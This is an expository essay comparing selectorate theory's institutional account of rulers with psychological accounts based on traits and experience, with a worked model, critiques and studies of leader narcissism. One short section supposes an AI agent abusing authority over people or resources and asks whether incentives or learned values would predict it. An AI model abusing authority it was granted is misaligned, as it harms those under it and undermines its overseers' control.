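# Selectorate theory and psychological explanations of how rulers behave

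## Two kinds of explanation for what rulers do

Selectorate theory is a political science account of why some governments serve their populations and others plunder them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it from the late 1990s. Its central claim is that a ruler's actions depend mainly on how many supporters the ruler must satisfy to stay in office. Rival explanations emphasize the ruler's character, the way holding office changes people, or the process that lets only some kinds of people rise to power.

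Selectorate theory starts from the puzzle of why leaders who produce peace and prosperity lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery endure (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues 2005, *The Logic of Political Survival*). Democratic leaders keep their jobs only about half as long as autocrats, although people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people under despots (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*). In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with the 179 most autocratic. Income per head grew by 3.04 percent a year under the democrats and 1.78 percent under the autocrats. Over fifty years, those rates turn $500 into roughly $2,200 and $1,200. (The article prints $4,480 for the democratic case,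 about twice what its growth rate yields.) Yet nearly half of the democratic leaders had left office within about a year, against a third of the autocrats, and a quarter of the autocrats but almost no democrats lasted more than eight years.

Democratic leaders leave office sooner, which is perhaps unsurprising since voters can remove them. The harder part of the puzzle concerns rulers who depend on only a few supporters. The 2001 article compares two groups of leaders. The first had an exceptionally good record: their countries stayed out of military conflict and had income growth in the top quarter of all countries. The second led countries with an exceptionally large black-market premium on foreign currency. This premium is the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price, and it enriches anyone the government allows to buy at the official rate. The table shows how many years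 each kind of leader had a 50, 25 or 10 percent chance of lasting.

| Supporters needed, and record | 50 percent | 25 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, growth and peace | 5.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Few, black-market premium | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Many, growth and peace | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Many, black-market premium | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Leaders who need many supporters last longer with the good record at every point. Among leaders who need few, the good record helps at first, and the black market helps later if they survive the dangerous early years. However, growth and currency rackets are not opposite ends of one scale, so the figures link long tenure to rackets more firmly than to poverty as such. Long tenure may also be partly a cause of the rackets. Bueno de Mesquita himself reported in a Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), that leaders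 provide less to the public the longer they have been in office.

### Bad people, bad incentives, and who gets in

A psychological explanation attributes what rulers do to their traits, experiences or changes of mind in office, while an institutional explanation attributes it to the rules and dependencies they face. Most people first explain a ruinous government psychologically, by assuming that its ruler is greedy or cruel. Economists have a kinder psychological explanation, in which the ruler means well but is ignorant or misled by ideology.

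Smith explained the institutional view in a New York talk, Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). He told the audience to forget the labels "democracy" and "dictatorship" and ask how many people a leader has to keep happy. He put the number at about 35 million voters for an American president, and at seven or eight people for Kim Jong-il, then ruler of North Korea. His favourite case was FIFA, football's world governing body, where by his account 12 committee votes were enough to win the right to host a World Cup with a budget of about $4 billion. With so few votes needed, a bidder does better to buy them than to improve the stadiums, even if football officials are no more dishonest than other people.

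Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2019) present the same idea as a simple game. A politician gains 5 from holding office and loses 10 by working hard for the voters, so a self-interested politician will not work hard. If the value of office rises to 20, the same politician has a reason to work hard, provided that the voters re-elect only those who do.

The slides also quote James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist* 57 that a constitution should first obtain wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. The first task is a matter of selection, the process that decides which kinds of people come to hold power, and the second is a matter of incentives. Besley (2005) observes in *Political Selection* that almost every major episode of economic change in the past 200 years has been associated with particular personalities coming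 to power, and argues that institutions systematically influence who these people are. The economist Frederico Finan likewise points to evidence that individual leaders matter for policy at every level, from national executives to local politicians.

Selection makes it hard to separate the effects of character and incentives, because a ruler's character explains the behavior but institutions determine which characters gain power. A country with bad institutions and a bad ruler therefore fits all the explanations. The political scientist Brian Klaas drew on more than 500 interviews with leaders for *Corruptible*, a book about this problem. Its questions, as listed in the University of Oxford's announcement, include whether power corrupts people, whether corrupt people seek power, and whether bad systems are to blame.

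### The terms of the theory

The selectorate, or S, is everyone who has some formal chance of belonging to the group that keeps a ruler in office. The winning coalition, or W, is the smallest group of selectorate members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give two examples. When Richard I of England died on 6 April 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose among three candidates for the throne. Those 198 people were the selectorate, and any winning coalition had to come from among them. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, so its selectorate numbered in the millions. But his winning coalition was tiny, consisting of the Republican Guard and his close kinsmen in the Tikriti clan.

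Iraq also shows why neither S nor W simply measures democracy. Everyone could vote, but this barely affected whom the ruler had to please. The definitions of S and W also don't include courts, a free press or civil liberties. The theorists treat many of these as effects that a large winning coalition tends to produce.

Rulers keep their coalitions loyal with two sorts of benefit. Public goods, such as security, clean water or the rule of law, benefit everyone in a society. Private goods, such as cash, contracts or legal impunity, go only to members of the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, use a simple example to show why the size of the coalition should affect the mixture. A ruler has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the coalition has 10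 members, the ruler can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 members, the two options are worth the same. The calculation does not depend on the ruler's character or on the welfare of anyone outside the coalition.

The size of the selectorate affects how loyal coalition members are. If an officer of the Republican Guard thought of backing a rival to Saddam Hussein, the rival would promise him rewards. But once in power, the rival could fill his coalition from millions of other Iraqis, and the officer might well be left out. An English baron in 1199 ran less of a risk, because a new king had fewer people to choose from. This risk makes coalition members tend to stay with the incumbent when the winning coalition (W) is small relative to the selectorate (S), a tendency called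 the loyalty norm. Where the norm is strong, the ruler can spend less on keeping supporters and so has a larger surplus, which is the revenue left to the ruler's discretion once the coalition is loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive these results from a repeated game between a ruler, a challenger and the selectorate.

### Where the theory came from

Selectorate theory's interest in the size of coalitions goes back to William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Riker used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to argue that politicians build coalitions just large enough to win, because every further member means smaller shares for the rest. If three parties hold 40, 26 and 25 of 100 seats, the two smaller ones have reason to shut out the largest, since together they hold a majority of 51. In Academic Influence's *How game theory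 and competition explain politics*, Bueno de Mesquita recalls reading the book at about 19 and finding an error in one of its main theorems. Riker hired him at the University of Rochester in 1973, according to The Legacy Project's *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita*. Riker had asked how large a coalition politicians will choose to build, whereas selectorate theorists mostly take the required size as given by a country's institutions and ask what follows from it. In an early application to war, *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue that democracies seldom fight one another because leaders with large winning coalitions need successful policies to stay in office, and so put more resources into the wars they fight and start only those they expect to win. *The Logic of Political Survival*, first published in 2003, set out the general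 theory with historical cases and statistical tests, and in 2011 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith turned it into a popular book, *The Dictator's Handbook*. It advises rulers to depend on as few people as possible, draw them from a large pool, tax heavily, pay supporters well, and never help the people at the supporters' expense.

### What "predicts better" means

Despite the cynicism of that advice, the theorists accept that rulers differ. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Smith granted that rulers with small coalitions have a lot of discretion. He said that Deng Xiaoping and the leadership before him both chose policies that kept them in power in China, but Deng's made the economy grow, while the earlier ones killed millions of people. Bueno de Mesquita argued that leaders vary but that institutions constrain them much more. Testing this claim first requires defining how to compare the effects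 of leaders and institutions.

One factor predicts a ruler's conduct better than another if knowing it does more to narrow down what the ruler will do. The test is to vary each factor while holding the other fixed and compare how much conduct changes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that conduct means the percentage of the budget a ruler spends on public goods, and that there are only two kinds of ruler and two kinds of coalition.

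| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ruler | 10 | 60 |
| Public-spirited ruler | 30 | 70 |

Moving from a small coalition to a large one raises spending on public goods by 50 points under the greedy ruler and by 40 under the public-spirited one. Replacing the greedy ruler with the public-spirited one raises spending by 20 points if the coalition is small and by 10 if it is large. On average, coalition size changes spending by 45 points and character changes it by 15, so coalition size is the better predictor in this imaginary world.

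Character matters twice as much under a small coalition as under a large one, an interaction that the averages don't show. Character is the better guide to whether a country's next dictator will be worse than the last, even if coalition size has the larger effect overall, because the coalition has stayed the same. The result also depends on which cases are compared. If every country had a small coalition, coalition size could not predict any differences between them, and character would account for the whole gap between 10 and 30. In real data, each cell would hold many rulers with varying figures, so a gap between two averages would mean little unless it was large compared with that variation.

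Selection makes the effects of coalition and character harder to separate. If large-coalition systems let only public-spirited people rise and small-coalition systems only greedy ones, an observer would see just two of the four cells, 10 and 70, and could not tell how much of the 60-point gap was due to the coalition. Even knowing all four cells would not settle the question, because the split depends on the order of the changes. If the coalition changes first and then the ruler, the coalition accounts for 50 points and character for 10. If the ruler changes first, the coalition accounts for 40 and character for 20. The most useful evidence comes from cases that separate the two, where one person ruled under two sets of institutions, as Leopold II did in Belgium and the Congo, or several people ruled in turn under the same ones.

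### The same question about AI

Artificial intelligence raises a similar question wherever an AI system holds power over people or resources. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, often partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model connected to software tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Its learned values are the stable tendencies it acquires in training and carries from one situation to another. These correspond roughly to a ruler's character. The people who can reward the agent, correct it or switch it off correspond to institutions, and developers'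 and customers' choice of which system to put in charge corresponds to selection. If such an agent abuses its authority, the question is whether the incentives around it or its learned values would have predicted the abuse better. The comparison with rulers is imperfect, because reinforcement learning turns past incentives into present values far more directly than anything in a politician's career. A fair test has to separate the rewards that shaped the agent in training from those it faces when it acts.

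## The institutional view: how selectorate theory works

Selectorate theorists use a repeated game to predict a ruler's conduct from his incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published a compact version of it in 2002. The ruler in the game wants only to stay in office and, once that is safe, to keep as much of the revenue as possible. The first assumption is weaker than it looks, because a politician needs office to achieve any other political end. A reformer therefore wants to stay in office as much as a thief does. The second is a real assumption about character, and the theorists relax it when they write about actual dictators.

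### One round of the game

A round begins with a fixed revenue. The ruler names a coalition and spends the money on public goods and on private goods shared equally among the coalition's members, though he may leave some unspent. The challenger then names a coalition and makes his own offer. To win, he must draw enough people away from the ruler's coalition to bring it below W and gather W supporters himself. A ruler who wants to save money pays exactly W people, so the challenger needs to draw away only one of them. He therefore courts the ruler's least attached supporter and fills the rest of his coalition with people who currently receive no private goods.

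In the model, each member of the selectorate feels slightly closer to some leaders than to others, perhaps through friendship or a shared ideology. The incumbent has already chosen the people who feel closest to him, but nobody learns how close they are to the challenger until he has taken office. The challenger will then keep the people closest to him and drop the rest, possibly including those who put him in power, and he cannot make a binding promise beforehand. Anyone considering defecting therefore has a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition, because all S members of the selectorate are equally likely to get one of the W places.

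A challenger can offer at most to spend the entire revenue in his first round. After that he would be an incumbent and would spend only what he had to. A defector can therefore expect one large payment and then a W/S chance of regular ones, while a loyal supporter is certain to keep getting smaller payments. The incumbent must spend at least enough to make the least attached supporter indifferent between defecting and staying loyal, and the rest of the revenue is the surplus.

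### A worked example

The numbers that follow simplify the model, and the payoff formula is not the one in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Suppose that a coalition member's payoff in each round is

√x + (E − x)/W

where E is the ruler's total spending and x is the part that goes to public goods. Because of the square root, each further unit of public goods is worth less than the one before. The second term is the member's share of the private goods. People outside the coalition get only √x. Revenue, R, is 100. The discount factor, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, is 0.5. Later rounds then count for 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, so the whole future weighs as much as the present round. Personal attachments are small enough to ignore.

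Start with the split between public and private goods. Moving one more unit from private to public spending costs each member 1/W and brings each member 1/(2√x). The two are equal when √x = W/2, so the best level of public spending is

x = W²/4

This gives public goods spending of 4 for a coalition of 4, 25 for a coalition of 10, and 100, the entire revenue, for a coalition of 20. Any larger coalition also gets only public goods, because no revenue is left for anything else.

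The challenger would choose the same level of public spending, since his coalition would be the same size. A supporter's choice therefore depends only on private goods. The challenger can put R − W²/4 into them in his first round, and the incumbent puts E − W²/4 into them in every round. A loyal member counts the incumbent's payment twice, once for the present and once for the future. A defector counts the challenger's payment once and adds a W/S chance of the incumbent-sized payment later. Setting the two equal and multiplying through by W gives

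2(E − W²/4) = (R − W²/4) + (W/S)(E − W²/4)

and solving for E gives the ruler's required spending:

E = [R + (1 − W/S)W²/4] / [1 + (1 − W/S)]

The middle equation also shows the effect of the loyalty norm. The incumbent can match the challenger while spending only 1/(2 − W/S) as much on private goods. That fraction is just over half when W/S is close to zero, and two thirds when W is half of S.

With S = 1,000 and W = 4, for instance, the challenger can offer 96 in private goods, or 24 to each supporter. The incumbent needs to spend only 48.1 on private goods, or 12.0 per supporter. With another 4 for public goods, the incumbent spends about 52 in total and has a surplus of about 48. The table gives the results for several institutions.

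| S | W | Public spending | Private goods per member | Surplus | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 12.0 | 48 | 14.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 13.3 | 43 | 15.3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 3.8 | 37 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 5.0 | 25 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10 |

Patience makes supporters worse off, because those who care more about the future fear exclusion more, so the ruler can pay them less today. If the discount factor rises to 0.9, the future counts nine times as much as the present, and a ruler with S = 1,000 and W = 4 can keep about 86 of the 100. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this contradicts much of the literature on cooperation, in which patience usually helps people reach good outcomes.

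The formulas hold only while W is no more than about half of S. Above that, the ruler can survive more easily by stopping the challenger from assembling W supporters. If S is 20 and installing a new leader takes 16 votes, five loyal people can block every challenge. Raising W further shrinks the group the ruler has to please, and the predictions about public goods reverse. The theorists suggest that this may be why such supermajority systems are rare.

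### What follows for policy, tenure and institutions

As the coalition in the example grows from 4 to 20, public spending rises from 4 to 100, although the ruler remains just as selfish. In this formula, the size of the selectorate changes only the private goods, whereas in the general model a ruler with a larger selectorate also spends less on public goods.

According to the 2002 article, a small coalition gives a ruler three motives for corruption. Rooting out corruption is a public good, so the ruler has little reason to do it. Letting supporters take bribes is also a convenient way to pay them, particularly where the state is bad at collecting taxes. And the ruler can steal the surplus. Policies that look foolish can also be ways to reward supporters. The political scientist Robert Bates, whom the article cites, described African governments that forced farmers to sell their crops to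 a state board below the world price and then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertilizer. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but a government can refuse fertilizer to farmers who back someone else.

The model explains less about tenure than the theorists' summaries suggest, because the incumbent always survives when everyone plays their best strategy. To explain why real rulers fall, the theorists conjecture that a ruler can use the surplus to buy back loyalty in a crisis. Rulers with small coalitions and large selectorates should then last longest, which fits the longer tenure of autocrats. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2000) reports that, over two centuries, the most autocratic leaders averaged 6.7 years in office and the most democratic 3.0. But these averages would also fit an explanation that doesn't involve the surplus, such as autocrats'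 ability to jail their rivals.

The table also shows which institutions each group would choose. The ruler does best with the small coalition and large selectorate that *The Dictator's Handbook* recommends, which in practice means universal suffrage and rigged elections. Outsiders want the largest possible coalition, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to emigrate to democracies if they can. Coalition members always gain from a smaller selectorate, because it gives them a better chance of a place in a new ruler's coalition, but their payoff first falls and then rises as the coalition grows. In a selectorate of 1,000, it falls from 14.0 in a coalition of 4 to about 8.7 in a coalition of 12, because more people share the private goods. It then rises to 10 in a coalition of 20, because the ruler has to spend more and keep less.

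The theorists use this dip to explain how monarchies opened up. While the court is small, the king and the courtiers both want to keep others out. Once it has grown past the turning point, the courtiers gain from expanding it further, while the king still loses. In the example, a member of the coalition of 4 would lose from any enlargement, even to 20, which suggests that the turning point is hard to reach. The court has to grow past it for some reason other than the courtiers' own interest.

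### What a well-meaning ruler can do

In their 2001 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call civic-mindedness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful public policy. In the worked example, a selfish ruler with a coalition of 20 spends the whole revenue on public goods, so civic-mindedness isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because a generous ruler with a coalition of 4 who did the same would give each supporter a payoff of 10, less than the 14.0 each needs to stay loyal, and would lose power.

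However, a generous ruler can spend the surplus on the public instead of keeping it. If the challenger would govern as an ordinary selfish incumbent once in power, a ruler with S = 1,000 and W = 4 can spend nearly 80 on public goods and about 20 on private ones. Each supporter then gets 8.9 from the public goods and 5.1 from the private goods, again totaling 14.0, while outsiders get 8.9 instead of 2. With a coalition of 10, outsiders can get anything from 5 to 10, depending on what the ruler wants. With a coalition of 20, they get 10 whether the ruler is generous or selfish.

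So even under the theory itself, much depends on the ruler's character when the coalition is small. Replacing the selfish ruler with a wholly public-spirited one gains the outsiders 6.9, compared with 8 from expanding the coalition from 4 to 20. The model alone can't show that institutions matter much more than character, because that also depends on how many rulers resemble the public-spirited one.

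In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) writes that an autocrat who has paid off the coalition is free to do good works with what is left, and he names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping as rulers who did. But he thinks few autocrats are civic-minded and most of those few have bad ideas about how to help. Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro seem to him to have wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but Mao's Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution brought China enormous hardship, and Cubans ate fewer calories per head under Castro than under the dictator he overthrew. Most autocrats, in his view, loot the state, as Ferdinand Marcos did in the Philippines and Mobutu Sese Seko did in Zaire.

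This is a reasonable argument for not relying on benevolent dictators, but it is also about what autocrats are like and what they believe, which the model does not specify. If most autocrats are looters, small-coalition politics could attract looters or office could turn people into them, and both are rival explanations. Bueno de Mesquita's argument is stronger for large coalitions. Leaders who depend on them have to act as if they were civic-minded, and he says that whether they really are is hard to tell and probably doesn't matter.

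A public-spirited autocrat who has spent the surplus also has no reserve for a crisis, a disadvantage the example leaves out. Accordingly, the 2001 article reports that the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to have shorter careers than those who concentrate on cronyism. If so, looters will be overrepresented among long-serving autocrats.

### Benefits that are neither public nor private

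The game lets the ruler provide only public and private goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's core assumptions do not unambiguously imply that leaders of more inclusive regimes rely on public goods. In their view, that result depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the core assumptions do not justify. Such leaders may instead be more likely to provide club goods, which many people can share but the provider can withhold from outsiders. A hospital in a district that votes for the government is roughly a club good.

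The worked example can show how much this could matter, although the calculation is not Arena and Nicoletti's. If the ruler, with a coalition of 20 in a selectorate of 1,000, can confine the benefits of public spending to the coalition at no extra cost, a defector risks losing those benefits too. The challenger can offer a payoff of 10 in the first round, but the incumbent keeps everyone loyal with a payoff of 5.05 in each round, which costs only 25.5. The surplus rises from zero to about 74, and outsiders get nothing. A selfish ruler would much prefer the club good, because being able to exclude people reduces the cost of keeping the coalition loyal.

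How far this damages the theory depends on how many benefits a government can restrict to its supporters. It can't easily defend only its own voters against an invasion, and courts that protect only supporters' property don't provide the rule of law. Roads, schools and subsidies are easier to direct to supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that every real policy mixes public and private aspects, and describe Bill Clinton's legislative programme as partly an attempt to shift resources towards the people who elected him. Arena and Nicoletti keep the size of the winning coalition at the centre of their revised version. Even if rulers rewarded large coalitions only with club goods, more people would receive those goods than under a small coalition. But there would no longer be a reason to expect a ruler who needs many supporters to look after everyone else as well.

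### Whether many supporters constrain a ruler better than few

Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that, contrary to selectorate theory, insiders can hold a dictator in check only when he shares power with a few actors. Almost any general or minister is weaker than the dictator, so insiders can threaten him only by acting together, which is harder the more distinct interests they have. People in a dictatorship hide their discontent, so army officers may never find out that party officials also want a rebellion. Even if they do, the two groups have to agree on what comes afterwards. A weak faction has no reason to trust a strong one to keep sharing power once the dictator is gone, so it may feel safer siding with him.

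Cohesion doesn't help insiders who have little power. Kaire's example is North Korea, where a single party holds most of the power that the leader doesn't, but that is very little. When insiders do have power, their ability to use it depends on their cohesion. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed for most of the twentieth century, could restrain its presidents until political reforms in 1977 and 1983 brought in genuine opposition parties and strengthened local authorities at the expense of the party's national elite. Later presidents were able to sideline powerful figures from organized labour and the oil industry. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe fought a rival movement inside his government by strengthening his own party and the army, which eventually became powerful enough to remove him.

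The Mexican case supports the selectorate theorists more than Kaire allows. Miguel de la Madrid, president in the 1980s, described the loyalty norm when he recalled that the old guard understood "they were not indispensable and that I had many options available". The reforms had enlarged the pool of possible supporters, which lowers W/S, and it isn't clear that they also enlarged the number he needed.

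The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about who has to organize a revolt. In the game, the challenger does it, and a single defection brings the ruler down, so supporters never need to trust one another. Kaire's insiders have no such organizer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues considered a similar case in 2002, in which a challenger needs only to break the ruler's coalition, not assemble one of his own. They conjectured that the ruler would then take on more supporters than necessary, so that several would have to defect at once. In that case, a large coalition would partly protect the ruler from its own members, much as Kaire describes.

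Kaire also differs from selectorate theorists in counting interests instead of people. A mass party with one chain of command may be more cohesive than a junta of three rival services. Kaire compiled indicators for 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 and estimated power-sharing and cohesion separately. The correlation between them was only 0.23, so neither is a good proxy for the other. A measure combining the two predicted governments' human rights records better than two existing measures of how far dictators monopolize power. This is evidence that cohesion matters, but neither existing measure captures coalition size (W), so the comparison doesn't show whether cohesion is a better predictor than W.

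### Whom to count

All of this assumes that an observer can tell who belongs to the selectorate and the coalition. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two concepts are in authoritarian systems where formal institutions for changing rulers are absent or inconsequential. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, for example, had a large selectorate because it held elections, but those elections had no effect on who ruled.

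In the worked example, a mistake about S matters little when the coalition is tiny. With W at 4, the surplus is 43 for a selectorate of 20 and 48 for one of 1,000. A mistake about W matters more. An observer who mistook a coalition of 10 for one of 4 would expect less than a sixth of the actual public spending. W can be hard to judge even in a democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give India a coalition score of 0.75 out of 1, although it generally scores between 0.90 and 0.95 on their index of democracy. They explain that local patrons in many constituencies can deliver votes in blocs, so a prime minister's party depends more on satisfying a few patrons than on satisfying the voters. They say the same of Chicago under Mayor Daley.

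This is plausible, but it risks being circular. An analyst who infers from patronage that the coalition is small cannot then use the coalition's size to predict the patronage. The theory needs an estimate of W that can be made without looking at the policies.

### Supporters who fear their own ruler

The surplus exists because supporters trust the incumbent to keep them but cannot trust the challenger to do so. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) points out that many autocrats give their inner circles no such security. Stalin and Mao purged their parties, and Kim Jong-un has had relatives and senior officials executed. In Ethiopia, factional struggles within the ruling council, the Derg, had destroyed nearly all of its chief founders by the end of the 1970s.

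Zeilberger's model keeps the rest of the game but makes supporters as unsure of the incumbent as they are of the challenger, which removes the incumbent's advantage. To keep anyone loyal, the ruler has to match the challenger's best offer, which takes the entire revenue and leaves no surplus. The effect is concentrated in autocracies, where coalitions are small. In the worked example with S at 1,000, a member's payoff while in the coalition rises from 14 to 26 in a coalition of 4, but only from 8.8 to 12.5 in a coalition of 10. In a coalition of 20 it doesn't change, because the ruler was already spending everything.

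Real cases lie between the two extremes, as Zeilberger acknowledges, because time in office always reveals something about a ruler. Suppose the four supporters in the example expect one purge before the next round, with an even chance of surviving it, and security after that. The ruler then has to spend about 76 in the present round and keeps 24, half the usual surplus.

Purges thus frighten supporters into demanding more money up front, a cost that dictators may overlook. Zeilberger adds that members of an inner circle may even have a reason to tolerate purges, because survivors are better paid. A country's policy could therefore change with the mood of the inner circle while W and S stayed the same, which would make a ruler's conduct harder to predict from those two numbers alone.

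However, the model does not fit its own leading examples well. A ruler who must spend more should provide more public goods as well as more private ones, and public goods in this literature include civil liberties such as freedom of assembly. Yet Stalin's Soviet Union and Idi Amin's Uganda did not become freer as the purges went on. Zeilberger suggests that roads and liberties may not belong in the same category, since a ruler can supply one without the other. Alternatively, the purges may have weakened potential challengers so much that supporters still thought the incumbent the safer choice.

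## The psychological view: the ruler's character and the effect of office

Selectorate theorists assume that rulers want above all to stay in office, and that they can tell what will keep them there. Psychological explanations question both assumptions. A ruler may care more about something else, such as glory or revenge, and one who does want to survive can still misjudge how. Suppose winning a war would raise a president's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points and losing it would lower that chance by 10. If the real chance of winning is 30 percent, going to war lowers the chance of re-election by 4 points on average. A president who thinks the chance of winning is 70 percent expects a 4-point gain, and attacks. Voters set the rewards in this example, but the president goes to war because of overconfidence. Every leader has to judge how to respond to incentives, so this argument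 applies even to those with large coalitions.

Two separate claims support the psychological view: that rulers bring different lasting traits and experiences to office, and that office itself changes them. Both may be true, since *Power and Autistic Traits*, which draws partly on laboratory studies of people made to feel powerful, suggests that power often strengthens existing tendencies.

### Life before office

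Biographical facts are the easiest to measure. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, used the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. With Cali Ellis, they later built a scale of risk-taking from such experiences for the book *Why Leaders Fight*. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*, Horowitz names Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as soldiers without combat experience, who knew military life but had never faced death in battle. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis explain the finding about rebels on the Cambridge Blog. Most rebellions fail, so anyone who joins one is probably a risk-taker,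 and anyone who reaches power that way has learned that taking risks works.

They add that these experiences don't predict behaviour perfectly. Jimmy Carter, for example, served in the navy without seeing combat but was one of the less warlike American presidents. The pattern also doesn't prove that the experience itself caused the behaviour. Former rebels often govern countries that have just had a civil war, where coalitions may be small and neighbours hostile, and either could make another war more likely. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) still describes the effect of military service on political elites as "a central puzzle".

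The effect of a leader's age shows more clearly how character and institutions combine. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz and Stam report on more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, but the pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government. Age and regime type together therefore predict this behavior better than either does alone.

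### Traits from speech and from expert ratings

Service records don't show traits such as distrust and vanity, and few heads of government will take a personality test. The political scientist Margaret Hermann therefore developed leadership trait analysis, which infers a leader's traits from his or her words. The seven traits are belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and focus on tasks rather than relationships. To score conceptual complexity, for example, a coder or a computer program compares how often the leader uses words like "possibly" and "sometimes" with how often they use words like "always" and "certainly". Hermann expects leaders who score high on both need for power and belief in control to challenge the constraints around them, and leaders who score low on both to respect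 them. If she is right, the same institutions will restrain some rulers more than others.

Software has made the method much less laborious, and *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)*, by Schafer and Lambert, now offers scores based on more than 54 million words. But a leader's words also depend on speechwriters, events and the audience, so researchers often prefer interviews to prepared speeches. In *Turkey's Erdoğan*, Kesgin (2019) built separate profiles of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan from his interviews with Turkish and with foreign journalists, and a lasting trait should appear in both.

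The main alternative is to ask experts. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, with 143 other candidates in elections held between 2016 and 2019. After each election, scholars of the country's politics rated the candidates by answering two questions per trait. More than 1,800 scholars took part, about six per candidate. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Psychopathy here means callousness and impulsiveness within the normal range, and Machiavellianism means a tendency to manipulate people.

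| Trait | Strongmen | All others | Right-wing others | Gap from all others, in standard deviations | Gap from right-wing others, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A standard deviation is the typical distance between one candidate's score and the group average, so a gap of 1 is large. Nai and Toros report smaller gaps, such as 0.67 for psychopathy, because they use a formula for two groups of equal size. The table's last two columns adjust for the actual group sizes. The gaps shrink when the comparison is with other right-wing candidates, and those for Machiavellianism and emotional stability become only marginally significant. Candidates who are not strongmen can also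 score high. Emmanuel Macron, for example, scored above 3.5 for narcissism.

### Narcissism in the White House

Researchers have studied narcissism in American presidents more closely than any other trait of heads of government. They usually mean grandiose narcissism, a domineering and flamboyant style accompanied by a sense of entitlement. Everyone has it to some degree. Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, estimated it for the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. Most of their data came from 121 experts, mostly biographers, who each completed a long personality questionnaire about the president they had studied. Experts on the same president agreed fairly well about grandiose narcissism, with an average correlation of 0.68 between pairs.

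Historians ranked narcissistic presidents higher overall and considered them more persuasive and better in a crisis. These presidents also won more of the popular vote and initiated more legislation, but they behaved less ethically and faced more impeachment resolutions in Congress. Narcissism therefore predicts how presidents behave but doesn't show which of them are good for the country.

Research on war challenges selectorate theory most directly. Harden (2021), in *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, rejects the assumption that every leader puts political survival or national security first. He argues that narcissists care most about looking strong and competent, and think about re-election only when they believe it is at risk. In a companion study, he counted the disputes that the United States started alone against another great power between 1897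 and 2009. Most never became wars. In 1969, for instance, Richard Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed bombers towards the Soviet Union. Highly narcissistic presidents were six times as likely as average ones to start such a dispute in any given year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump's narcissistic tendencies raise alarm about the war in Iran* (2026). An early version of the study, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), explains that most leaders turn to opponents they can easily beat, whereas narcissists prefer to take on prestigious ones alone.

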